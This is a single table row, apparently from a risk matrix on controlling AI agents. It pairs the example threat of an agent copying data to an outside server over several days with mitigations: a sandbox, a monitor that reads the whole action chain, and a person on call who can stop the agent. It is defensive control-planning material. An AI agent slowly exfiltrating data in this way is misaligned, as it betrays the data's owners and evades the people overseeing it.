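| Irreversible, slow, rare | Copying data to an outside server over several days | A sandbox, a model monitor that reads the whole action chain, and a person on call who can stop the agent |
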